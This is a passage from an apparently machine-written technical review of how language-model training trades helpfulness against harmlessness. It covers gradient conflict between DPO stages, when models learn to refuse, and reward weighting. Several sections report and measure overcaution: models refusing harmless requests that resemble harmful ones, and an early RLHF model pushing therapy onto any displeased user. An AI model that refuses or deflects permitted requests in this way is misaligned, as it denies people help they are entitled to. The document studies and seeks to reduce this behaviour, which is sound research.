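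| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instruction following | −0.001 | +0.81 |

All eight mean angles lie between 88.4° and 90.4°, although the effects on the first objective range from serious damage to large gains. In the two HH-RLHF runs, the damage was roughly 70 times the amount predicted from the cosine under the simple assumptions above.

The UltraFeedback runs are the most revealing, because instruction following and honesty reinforce each other in that dataset. The second stage roughly doubled the first objective's margin, so a good test of conflict should have given a clearly positive cosine, but the cosines were +0.004 and −0.001. Unequal gradient lengths probably don't explain this, because they would raise the ratio in one order and lower it in the other, and the ratio is close to 1 in both. If the method missed such a strong positive relationship, it could also have missed a negative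 one.

The largest cosine, +0.028, comes from training on harmlessness after helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF. Bhandari and colleagues note that the helpfulness margin rose in this run, which fits the positive sign. But the share of helpfulness pairs on which the model had improved over the original model fell by about ten percentage points. A few large gains can raise the average margin while many other pairs get worse, and the cosine for a whole batch can be skewed in the same way.

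Bhandari and colleagues also checked the HH-RLHF data for contradictory labels. The helpful and harmless halves share only 0.86% of their prompts, counting exact matches, and no pair appears in both with its label reversed. They therefore call the conflict distributional, meaning that the two objectives come with different kinds of prompts. But a label can only be reversed if the same prompt appears in both halves, so the check had hardly any chance of finding one. The two halves could still push shared parameters in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of killing a computer process and killing a neighbour.

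### Movement of the adapter

As a second check, Bhandari and colleagues compared the adapter after the first stage with its total change during the second. The change was nearly orthogonal to the first-stage adapter, with cosines from −0.007 to +0.004, and between 4.5% and 16.1% of its length. They infer that later training moves the adapter sideways instead of reversing what it learned earlier.

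This comparison is probably uninformative, because random starting values dominate the adapter's length. LoRA adds a pair of small matrices to each weight matrix that it adapts. By default, PEFT, the software library they used, fills one matrix of each pair with random numbers and the other with zeros. Their adapter has 224 such pairs and a rank of 32, and with the default settings each random matrix has an expected squared length of 32/3. The random numbers alone therefore have a total length of about

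$$\sqrt{224 \times \tfrac{32}{3}} \approx 48.9.$$

The lengths they report after the first stage range from 48.8 to 49.4, for runs of about 58 to 875 steps. If they kept the default settings, they mostly compared the second stage's movement with a random direction, which would look orthogonal whatever the first stage had taught. Subtracting the adapter's starting values before the comparison would have isolated what it learned.

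### Evidence from other preference training

Chen and colleagues report that the labels conflict in 60% of their 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, meaning that the summary annotators preferred for quality was the less concise one. In the idealised case described earlier, where the cosine is $1 - 2p$ for a share $p$ of conflicting pairs, this rate would give −0.2 at the start of training. The real value could be quite different, because the formula assumes that the pairs are unrelated, while a preference for shorter text probably pushes the model in a similar direction on many of them.

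They also work through a small example with two prompts, where the objectives' labels disagree on both. The model starts out undecided on the first prompt, and on the second it favours the response that the first objective's label rejects. The gradients are $(1, -1.76)$ and $(-1, 0.24)$, which have a cosine of about −0.68. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so the first gradient is much larger on the second prompt. Complete disagreement between labels therefore doesn't make the batch gradients exactly opposite.

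For RLHF, the evidence comes from scores. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on either reward alone pushed the other score far below the starting model's. These scores show a strong trade-off, but they don't measure the angle between the gradients at any given step. Their method uses both gradients to choose each update, but computes them only for the last layer to save memory.

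### Negative cosines in ordinary fine-tuning

Clearer signs of opposition come from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared safety gradients with task gradients while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The task data were harmful requests with compliant answers, grade-school maths problems, or requests for database queries. The cosine between the two gradients was strongly negative on the harmful data. On the maths and database-query data, it moved above and below zero from step to step, and they describe the correlation as mostly negative.

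The model also became less safe. After five epochs, it failed to refuse 7.6% of malicious instructions when trained on the maths data and 28.5% when trained on the code data, up from 1.5% before training. To test whether the opposing part of the gradient was responsible, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training, but whenever the task gradient conflicted with the gradient from a single refusal example, they removed the part of the task gradient that lay in the main safety directions. The failure rate was then zero for both tasks. This is better evidence than the cosines alone that the opposing part contributed to the decline, because the researchers changed the gradient and measured the effect on behaviour.

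The result doesn't carry over directly to helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Maths problems and database queries train a skill, while helpfulness data compare answers to many kinds of requests. The harmful data train the model to comply with requests it should refuse, so a conflict with safety is almost inevitable. The losses also differ. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of one fixed answer, and making a response more likely to begin as a worked solution makes it less likely to begin as a refusal. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so any change that affects both equally cancels out.

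Refusals are also unusually similar to one another. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the Llama model, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. The main directions from a single safety example also overlapped closely with those from a full batch. A gradient this consistent is easier to detect than one from varied preference pairs, where much of each batch's gradient may be specific to its examples.

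### What a cosine near zero can hide

In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. People often use this to explain why gradients in large models look orthogonal, but it doesn't fully explain Bhandari and colleagues' numbers. Their adapter has about 84 million parameters, so the typical size by chance would be about 0.0001, and a cosine of −0.007 is about 60 times that size. But gradients don't spread evenly over all dimensions. If they varied in only 10,000 independent directions, the typical size would be 0.01, and −0.007 could easily arise by chance.

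Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ran into the same problem of scale. They compared the gradients of 500 ordinary instruction-following examples with the direction from an aligned model back to its pretrained version. The cosines over all parameters were only about 0.006, but they still found significant correlations between the size of an example's gradient and how closely it matched that direction.

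They then looked at one set of attention weights in the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model. The average cosine there was 0.029 for examples with large gradients and 0.027 for examples with moderate ones. When they kept only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most, the averages rose to 0.119 and 0.104. The correlation with gradient size did not get stronger; it went from 0.50 to 0.41. The choice of weights made the cosine about four times as large without revealing a stronger relationship, so its absolute size means little without a baseline. (Bach and colleagues compare gradients with a difference in weights, so their figures say nothing about how often two objectives conflict.)

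Noise from small batches is probably a more serious problem. Each training gradient came from at most 32 preference pairs in the HH-RLHF runs and at most 8 in the UltraFeedback runs. Each is the average gradient for the objective plus noise from the particular pairs in the batch. The noise in two separate batches is mostly unrelated, so it adds little to the inner product of their gradients, but it makes both gradients longer, which pulls the cosine towards zero.

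The size of this effect can be estimated by comparing different batches for the same objective. Let $c_A$ be the typical cosine between two batches for objective $A$, and $c_B$ the same for $B$. If the noise is independent, then approximately

$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \sqrt{c_A\, c_B}\;\cos_{\text{true}},$$

where the true cosine is the one between the average gradients. If two batches for the same objective typically have a cosine of 0.02, a measured value of −0.007 implies a true cosine of −0.35. If they typically have a cosine of 0.5, it implies only −0.014. Bhandari and colleagues don't report this baseline, so their figures are compatible with substantial conflict and with almost none. Averaging several readings doesn't fully solve the problem, because they used the same fixed batch each time.

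The true average can also be close to zero while individual prompts conflict sharply. Harmlessness training might oppose helpfulness on requests that sound dangerous and support it on others, and the two effects would cancel in a single cosine for the whole batch. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the model's preference for the chosen response fell on average across the helpfulness pairs but grew on 39% of them.

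The restriction to LoRA parameters, which add only about 1% to the model's total, matters little for explaining these runs, because the original weights were frozen and their gradients had no effect on training. It matters more for predicting what would happen if training updated every weight. The last-layer shortcut that Li and colleagues use has a different problem, because it ignores the other layers, which training also changes. Bach and colleagues found their directional relationship in parts of the last layer but not in the middle layers, which suggests that one layer can't represent the others.

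Even when the two gradients are orthogonal, the optimiser can also produce an update that improves one objective and worsens the other. Suppose the direction of fastest improvement is $(10, 1)$ for harmlessness and $(1, -10)$ for helpfulness, so their inner product is zero. AdamW divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. If it is following a steady harmlessness gradient, it therefore moves both coordinates by about the same amount, in the direction $(1, 1)$. A step of $\eta(1, 1)$ improves harmlessness by $11\eta$ but reduces helpfulness by $9\eta$.

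### How small effects add up

A small negative cosine can matter if the push is consistent. Suppose the gradients for $A$ and $B$ have the same length $G$ and stay constant, with a cosine of −0.02. A step of size $\eta$ on $A$ improves $A$ by $\eta G^2$, and a step on $B$ reduces $A$ by $0.02\,\eta G^2$. After 1,000 steps on $B$, the loss on $A$ is

$$1000 \times 0.02\,\eta G^2 = 20\,\eta G^2,$$

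which is what 20 steps on $A$ would gain. Random noise tends to cancel over so many steps, but a consistent push doesn't.

By the same calculation, accumulation can explain the 69% fall in the helpfulness margin only if the measured cosine greatly understates the conflict, or if the optimiser's updates opposed helpfulness more than the raw gradients did. If the true cosine in the HH-RLHF run was −0.007, about 281 steps of harmlessness training would have undone only two steps of helpfulness training, which is far too little to explain the fall. If noise had hidden a true cosine of −0.35, they would have undone about 98 steps, which is much closer to the damage observed.

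### Other explanations for lost behaviour

Bhandari and colleagues suggest several alternatives to direct opposition: drift towards the new data, unequal signal strength, indirect movement of the parameters, and the absence of the earlier data. These are all plausible, but they don't remove the need for some opposition during training. For any smooth objective, the total change along the path that the parameters take is

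$$J_A(\theta_T) - J_A(\theta_0) = \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_T} \langle \nabla J_A(\theta),\, d\theta\rangle.$$

If $J_A$ is the average helpfulness margin and it falls, the parameters must have moved against its gradient along at least part of the path, so the movement can't have been orthogonal to the gradient throughout. We need to explain how this opposition arose and why the readings didn't show it.

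Curvature is one way for it to arise. Zhang and colleagues prove that an update exactly orthogonal to the safety gradient can still raise the safety loss by up to

$$\frac{L_s\,\eta^2}{2}\,\|d\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the update direction, $\eta$ is the step size and $L_s$ limits how quickly the safety gradient can change. With small steps this cost stays small, provided that every update is orthogonal to the current safety gradient. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee. A direction that is harmless at first can become harmful as the model moves and the gradient turns. If drift of this kind caused the forgetting, the cosine should start near zero and become more negative during the second stage. The mean cosines that Bhandari and colleagues report would partly hide such a trend.

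Unequal signal strength explains some of the differences between datasets, because the objective with the longer gradient can do more damage to the other at each step. Li and colleagues also treat unequal gradient lengths as a problem in itself. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training produced a margin about 15 times as large as on HH-RLHF, and later helpfulness training did not reduce it. On HelpSteer2, verbosity had the stronger signal and lost a smaller share of its margin than coherence did. But on HH-RLHF, the two objectives reached fairly similar margins when trained first, and both margins still shrank in the second stage. Signal strength may affect how much each objective loses, but it doesn't explain why the losses occur.

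The damage persisted because the second stage included none of the earlier helpfulness pairs, so even a weak push against helpfulness could continue uncorrected. This explanation fits the HH-RLHF results well, but something must still have caused the push.

A better experiment could separate these explanations. At each step, researchers would compute the inner product between the optimiser's update and the first objective's gradient, estimated on a large batch, and add up the results over the stage. If the total matched the observed fall in the margin, they could see which updates reduced it and whether the opposition was there from the start or developed as the model changed. If the total fell well short, curvature within individual steps would be the likelier cause.

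## Is safe behaviour learned early or late?

"Early" can mean near the start of a single training run, or in one of the first stages of a sequence that usually goes from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to preference training and further reinforcement learning. One plausible hypothesis for both senses is that models first learn to refuse anything that looks dangerous, and only later learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

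Testing this takes two measurements at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through). Let $h$ be the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, and $b$ the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that it refuses. The gap between their log-odds,

$$d = \log\frac{h}{1-h} - \log\frac{b}{1-b},$$

separates caution from discrimination. A model that moves from $h = 80\%$ and $b = 5\%$ to $h = 95\%$ and $b = 20\%$ looks much safer, but $d$ is 4.3 in both cases. It has become more cautious without getting any better at telling requests apart.

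If the hypothesis is right, $b$ should rise early along with $h$, and $d$ should grow later as $b$ falls and $h$ holds steady. Three results would count against it: $b$ stays low while $h$ rises, $b$ rises only late in training, or $d$ grows as much early in training as later.

### Why refusal is easy to learn

Early in their RLHF work, Bai and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to be both helpful and harmless, and it became over-cautious. They periodically scored its responses to held-out prompts, separating ordinary requests from crowdworkers' attempts to provoke harm, and compared the scores with those of the responses in their comparison data. The model's scores were in the upper tail of the data on the provocative prompts but typical on ordinary requests. The team concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness.

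Their explanation is that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. The model only has to learn to classify requests as harmful or not, which they expected to be easier than learning to be helpful. The policies from this period gave exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

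Because crowdworkers had steered the harmlessness conversations towards harm, the models never learned how to give sophisticated replies to harmful requests after the first turn. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. They also hoped to collect new harmlessness data in which crowdworkers would choose the best response.

The result doesn't prove that the model learned harmlessness faster in any absolute sense, because helpfulness and harmlessness are scored on different scales. A plain refusal could score near the top of the harmlessness scale. The model reached its limit on harmlessness before helpfulness, partly because the data kept that limit low.

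### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

If the task is only to classify requests, we still need to explain why models get the classification wrong in one direction. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this during supervised fine-tuning in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. The models became much safer but refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

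Their analysis traces how one training step on a toxic prompt $x$ changes the model's response to another prompt $x'$. It considers only the first token of the response, since the opening largely determines whether the model refuses. Let $z(x)$ be the model's scores for every possible first token, $\pi(x)$ the resulting probabilities, and $J(x)$ the matrix of derivatives of $z(x)$ with respect to the parameters. Let $e_r$ be the vector with a 1 at the refusal token and 0 elsewhere.

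1. The loss is the negative log-probability of the refusal token. Its gradient with respect to the scores is $\pi(x) - e_r$, which is large while the model is unlikely to refuse.
2. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta\, J(x)^\top (e_r - \pi(x))$.
3. The other prompt uses the same parameters, so to first order its scores change by

$$\Delta z(x') \approx \eta\, K(x',x)\,\big(e_r - \pi(x)\big), \qquad K(x',x) = J(x')\,J(x)^\top.$$

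The matrix $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients, one of a token score on $x'$ and one of a token score on $x$. This is the first-order rule for two objectives, applied to two prompts.

As a simplified example, suppose the first token can only refuse or comply, and the model refuses every prompt with probability 5%. Suppose also that $K$ acts like a single number, with invented values of 1 for the toxic prompt with itself, 0.8 for the toxic prompt with a lookalike, and 0.3 for the toxic prompt with an ordinary request. With $\eta = 0.5$, one training step on the toxic prompt raises its refusal probability to 12.0%, the lookalike's to 10.1% and the ordinary request's to 6.5%. The lookalike's increase is nearly three-quarters as large as the toxic prompt's, even though the lookalike never appeared in training.

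Computing the full kernel is infeasible for models of this size, so Lu and colleagues approximated it using the most likely tokens and a subset of the parameters. They measured the size of $K(x',x)$ relative to $K(x',x')$ for 25 toxic prompts, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary instructions. The similarity between toxic prompts and lookalikes was high from the start and stayed fairly stable during training. Standard fine-tuning therefore taught the models to refuse without separating the two kinds of prompt. One weakness of this measure is that it has no sign. A large value means that training on one prompt strongly affects the other, but only the models' behaviour shows that the effect is more refusal.

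The measure of behaviour was refusal probability, the sum of the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed list of refusal phrases. For one ordinary prompt, about what happens when a hurricane forms, it reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training Qwen2.5-1.5B. A model can put some probability on a refusal and still answer, so this doesn't mean that it refused 10% of ordinary prompts. The figure may also be slightly too high, because the list includes both "I'm not able" and a longer phrase that starts with it, so some probability counts twice.

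Refusal probability also rose sharply across 300 ordinary prompts, so the rise was not limited to the hurricane prompt. But on that prompt, the 7B and 8B models showed only minor fluctuations. Early refusal of ordinary requests may therefore be mainly a problem of small models. In all three models, however, the refusal probabilities for a toxic prompt and a lookalike rose and fell together, so refusal of lookalikes is not mainly a small-model problem.

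The training data probably account for the difference between ordinary prompts and lookalikes. The mix contained twenty ordinary answers for every refusal, which should bring refusals of ordinary requests back down, but it contained no lookalikes with helpful answers. As Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to refuse the toxic prompts in XSTest, its compliance with the lookalikes dropped sharply, and it still refused 27% of the lookalikes at the end of training. The first half of the hypothesis holds here, but the later improvement in discrimination didn't occur.

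### When over-refusal comes late

Preference training can produce a different pattern. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) applied DPO with varying amounts of safety data to instruction-tuned models and measured refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable in every model except Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where they spiked beyond 2,000 examples and passed 20% near 4,000. They stayed stable in Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct even with the largest training sets.

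Neither model fits the hypothesis well. Over-refusal came late in the Llama model and hardly changed in the Qwen model. But the amount of data is only a rough stand-in for time within a run, and both models had already learned a good deal about refusal before the experiment began. Still, the results show that a model can go through a lot of safety training before it becomes noticeably over-cautious.

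Refusal rates alone can also mislead readers about when a model becomes safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and tested them after every epoch with two automated judges, one for harmful content and one for compliance. For a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall, so measuring only refusals would have made the model seem less safe over time.

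### Before and after supervised fine-tuning

Models refuse some harmful requests before any training beyond pretraining. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often pretrained models refused the harmful queries in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. They then searched each model for a small set of neurons that could produce refusals on its own. Zeroing these neurons raised unsafe compliance on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 33–48% to 88–91%. Zeroing random sets of the same size had a much smaller effect.

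This is good evidence that pretraining produces some mechanism for refusal. It doesn't show that the mechanism distinguishes harmful queries from harmless ones, because the tests used only harmful queries, and neurons that triggered refusal of every query would also have passed. Tracking the neurons through safety fine-tuning doesn't establish when the mechanism forms either. The overlap between the sets found at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%, which suggests gradual change. But independent searches at a single checkpoint found sets that overlapped by only 26%, so there is no unique mechanism to track.

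Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brings the largest drop in unsafe answers, at least in OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers release checkpoints from each training stage. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7B models on two sets of harmful prompts. Between the pretrained model and the SFT checkpoint, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and from 35.4% to 4.8% on AILuminate. DPO then raised the share, and the final model, after reinforcement learning, was still less safe than the SFT checkpoint. In the version trained for step-by-step reasoning, SFT also brought most of the improvement, and DPO again raised the share of unsafe answers.

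Judged only on harmful prompts, safety comes early and later stages slightly erode it, but including harmless prompts changes this conclusion. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested the OLMo-3 SFT checkpoint and the final model on several sets of harmless prompts. They also built MSafeTemp, a dataset of harmful prompts in dozens of languages and lookalikes made by replacing the dangerous terms with harmless ones. The table combines their results with those of Latif and colleagues. All values are percentages, and lower is better.

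| Test | Measure | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| AILuminate | Unsafe answers | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| MSafeTemp, other languages | Unsafe answers | 5.6 | 15.1 |
| MSafeTemp, other languages | Over-refusal | 12.0 | 3.1 |
| MSafeTemp, English | Over-refusal | 45.5 | 12.9 |
| XSTest | Over-refusal | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | Over-refusal | 19.2 | 9.0 |
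| OR-Bench | Over-refusal | 10.1 | 52.5 |

On XSTest, the model became better at discriminating between safe and unsafe prompts after SFT. It refused fewer safe prompts, and neither checkpoint gave an unsafe answer to any unsafe prompt. In languages other than English, most of the change was a general shift towards compliance. Over-refusal fell by 9 points, but unsafe answers rose by almost 10, and $d$ rose only from 4.8 to 5.2.

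OR-Bench gives the opposite result. The final version of Qwen3.5 refused 80% of the OR-Bench prompts but under 3% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A gap this large probably reflects OR-Bench or its scoring as much as the model. Anyone who tracked over-refusal with only one benchmark could therefore find support for either answer on when it appears.

### What changes at DPO

A model can refuse a harmful request presented alone and still be easily swayed by other content in the prompt. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this at three training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B. They filled the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with both harmless and harmful requests, then added a new harmful request. The weights didn't change, so the experiment measures how each checkpoint responds to context, not how further training on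 such examples would affect it.

A regression related the log-odds of complying with the final request to the logarithm of one plus the number of examples of each kind. The coefficient for harmless examples was +0.092 after SFT, −0.011 after DPO and −0.012 after reinforcement learning. After SFT, adding 32 harmless examples therefore multiplies the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. The other two coefficients are not statistically significant, but with about 42,000 observations, they are precise enough to make an effect as large as the one after SFT very implausible.

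Dai and Patel place the change at DPO because the effect had disappeared by that checkpoint. Reinforcement learning lowered harmful compliance further but barely changed the coefficient. They suggest that SFT had tied the model's safety behaviour to its general cooperativeness, so examples of helpful responses to harmless requests also made it more willing to help with harmful ones. After DPO, the model treated the two more separately. They leave open whether its internal representations had changed in the same way.

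This is consistent with the finding that DPO made the 7B model less safe. One experiment counts unsafe answers to harmful requests, while the other measures how much that count changes when the prompt includes unrelated helpful content. A model could become both slightly more likely to answer harmful requests and less sensitive to harmless context. The models also differ in size and version.

We also can't credit the DPO algorithm, because the developers changed the data and the loss together. With general helpfulness data and no dedicated safety pairs, DPO can reduce refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found that it lowered a 1B model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 24 to 32 percentage points.

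### Does discrimination come later?

Neuwinger and colleagues provide a better test, because they ran both stages themselves. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on a mix of general instructions and MSafeTemp data, and then applied DPO. The table shows results on MSafeTemp prompts from held-out sources, averaged over languages other than English. Each cell gives the value before training, after SFT and after DPO. The last column is $d$, calculated from the other two columns by assuming that every harmful prompt without an unsafe answer was handled safely.

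| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Gap $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.5 → 2.3 → 0.5 | 12.5 → 14.2 → 8.0 | 4.1 → 5.5 → 7.7 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.7 → 2.1 → 0.5 | 29.6 → 13.8 → 6.0 | 4.5 → 5.7 → 8.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 15.1 → 1.5 → 0.8 | 3.1 → 20.2 → 13.7 | 5.2 → 5.6 → 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5 → 0.7 → 0.8 | 7.4 → 6.8 → 2.6 | 4.7 → 7.6 → 8.4 |

Olmo-3 fits the hypothesis closely. SFT removed nearly all of the unsafe answers but raised over-refusal to more than six times its previous level, so $d$ hardly moved. DPO then reduced over-refusal while unsafe answers kept falling. Llama-3.1 shows the opposite pattern, with most of its gain in discrimination coming during SFT and no rise in over-refusal. The two Apertus models improved at both stages, though more at DPO.

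Over-refusal fell during DPO in all four models, which is the most consistent pattern in the table. The drop also appeared with a second judge model in Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the only two models checked this way. But about 91% of the DPO pairs involved harmless requests that the model was supposed to answer. Such data should reduce over-refusal at any point in training, so the result doesn't show that the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones naturally develops late. Some of the measured over-refusal may also be reasonable caution, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked a prompt as harmless.

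The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. Models tend to learn crude refusal first when the early data pair dangerous prompts with refusals and include few harmless prompts that resemble them. They get better at telling the two apart when training includes examples of both, which often happens in a later stage because that is where developers put those examples.

If so, reversing the order should be possible, and Lu, Xu and colleagues did so. Before any safety training, they used less than a minute of GPU time to train each model's earlier layers to represent 500 toxic prompts differently from 250 lookalikes. This stage lowered the kernel similarity between the two kinds of prompt without teaching refusals, so later refusal training on toxic prompts should have had less effect on lookalikes.

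They then repeated the safety fine-tuning. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B refused 29% of the harmless prompts instead of 66%, while its share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding the same lookalikes to the fine-tuning data helped less, leaving over-refusal at 47%. With the extra stage, Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate fell from 41% to 15% and its share of safe responses from 93% to 91%, but its accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions also dropped, from 56% to 51%.

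## What does a fixed mix of the two objectives teach?

Many developers train for both goals at once and choose the balance in advance. They can set it through the share of prompts given to each goal, the weight on each loss, the weight on each reward when a response is scored on both goals, or the proportions in which they average the parameters of separately trained models. The same numbers can produce quite different models depending on which method the developers use.

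### Prompt shares and loss weights

Prompt shares and loss weights have nearly the same effect. If a share $p$ of the training examples carries helpfulness labels and the rest carry harmlessness labels, the expected gradient is

$$p\, g_{\text{help}} + (1-p)\, g_{\text{harm}},$$

which is also the gradient of a loss with weights $p$ and $1-p$. Drawing harmlessness examples three times as often as helpfulness examples therefore has the same average effect as giving their loss three times the weight, though the noise in each step differs. In RLHF, the share also determines how often the model practises on each kind of prompt. Bai and colleagues relied on this when they used more helpfulness prompts to correct their over-cautious model.

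They also tested loss weights, but on reward models. Because they had more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness comparisons, they trained on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{help}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Bai and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 cost 7.4% of helpfulness accuracy in a model with 13 million parameters, but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

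A likely reason is that the weight matters only when the network can't minimise both losses at once. If one setting of the parameters minimises both, it also minimises every positively weighted sum of them. Large reward models come closer to minimising both because they separate the two kinds of prompt better. The experiment doesn't show how much $\lambda$ would change an assistant trained on the reward models' scores.

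### What weighted rewards teach

Telling the prompts apart is no help when both rewards apply to the same response. Suppose the weights are $w_{\text{help}}$ and $w_{\text{harm}}$, they add up to 1, and training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{help}}\, r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + w_{\text{harm}}\, r_{\text{harm}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

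This is the formula behind DPO, with a weighted sum in place of the single reward. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same form for reinforcement learning in general, with the current policy instead of the reference model.

Suppose a model can answer a risky request in three ways. The helpfulness rewards are 0 for a refusal, 1 for a safe alternative and 2 for full compliance, and the harmlessness rewards are 2, 1.5 and −2. The reference model gives the three responses equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. With equal weights, the combined rewards are 1, 1.25 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 3.49 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 7.21 gives the probabilities in the middle row.

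| Weights (helpfulness / harmlessness) | Refusal | Safe alternative | Compliance | Mean helpfulness | Mean harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.11 |

The safe alternative is the most likely response whenever the helpfulness weight is between 1/3 and 7/9, but the model with equal weights still complies 14% of the time. The weights determine which response has the highest combined reward, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the model favours it. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.25 with equal weights raises the safe alternative to 73% and cuts compliance to 0.5%. A developer who sees too much compliance could therefore lower $\beta$ instead of shifting weight to harmlessness, since shifting weight would also produce more refusals. However, lowering $\beta$ would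 make the penalty less protective against errors in the reward model.

### Which trade-offs fixed weights can reach

In principle, fixed weights can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off between the two rewards. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* for reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, no reference-model penalty, and policies that may choose at random. If one policy achieves average rewards $(a, b)$ and another achieves $(c, d)$, a random policy can achieve any weighted average of the two pairs. The attainable pairs therefore form a convex shape, with no dents in its boundary. On this shape, a point is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two rewards with positive weights.

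The proof doesn't extend to policies that always give the same response to a prompt. If the safe alternative in the example had a harmlessness reward of −0.5 instead of 1.5, it would still be Pareto optimal among the three responses, since neither of the others beats it on both rewards. But choosing between refusal and compliance with a coin flip gives an average helpfulness of 1 and an average harmlessness of 0. That is as helpful as the alternative and less harmful, so no fixed weighting would make the alternative the best choice. We can't tell from average rewards whether a model that complies fully half the time is preferable to one that always gives a mildly unsafe answer.

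Fixed weights can also make the balance between rewards hard to control. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every random mixture of the two is Pareto optimal, and with equal weights they all score 0.5. The second action becomes the only best choice when the first reward's weight is 0.51, and the first action does when that weight is 0.49, so a developer who wanted a particular mixture couldn't select it by adjusting the weights. They recommend minimising the largest weighted shortfall from the best value of each reward. In their example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would then select average rewards of about 0.6 and 0.4.

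The reference-model penalty smooths out these jumps, but it can leave the policy worse on both objectives than it could be. In the three-response example, the policy trained with equal weights averages 0.76 on helpfulness and 1.20 on harmlessness, while always giving the safe alternative would score 1 and 1.5. The trained policy is optimal only because closeness to the reference model counts as a third objective. If $\beta$ stays at 1, no choice of weights reaches the Pareto front for the two rewards alone.

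The convexity argument doesn't carry over to real networks, because a network of fixed size can represent only some policies, and averaging two sets of parameters doesn't average the behaviour they produce. Training may also stop well short of the optimum. Developers therefore usually try several weights. Dai and colleagues tried seven when they compared fixed weighting with Safe RLHF. A weight that strongly favours one objective can greatly worsen the other. On BeaverTails, Chen and colleagues found that when harmlessness was weighted heavily, the methods that did best on it typically lost a lot of helpfulness, while their own method kept much more helpfulness with slightly lower harmlessness.

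The best mix also depends on how people use the model. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) reports results for a reproduction of Alpaca 7B across a range of weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. When the model gave a single response, the paper's method did no better than ordinary training on the weighted rewards. When a separate step picked the best of several responses, the method achieved better trade-offs because its model produced more varied responses.

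### Why equal weights may not be equal

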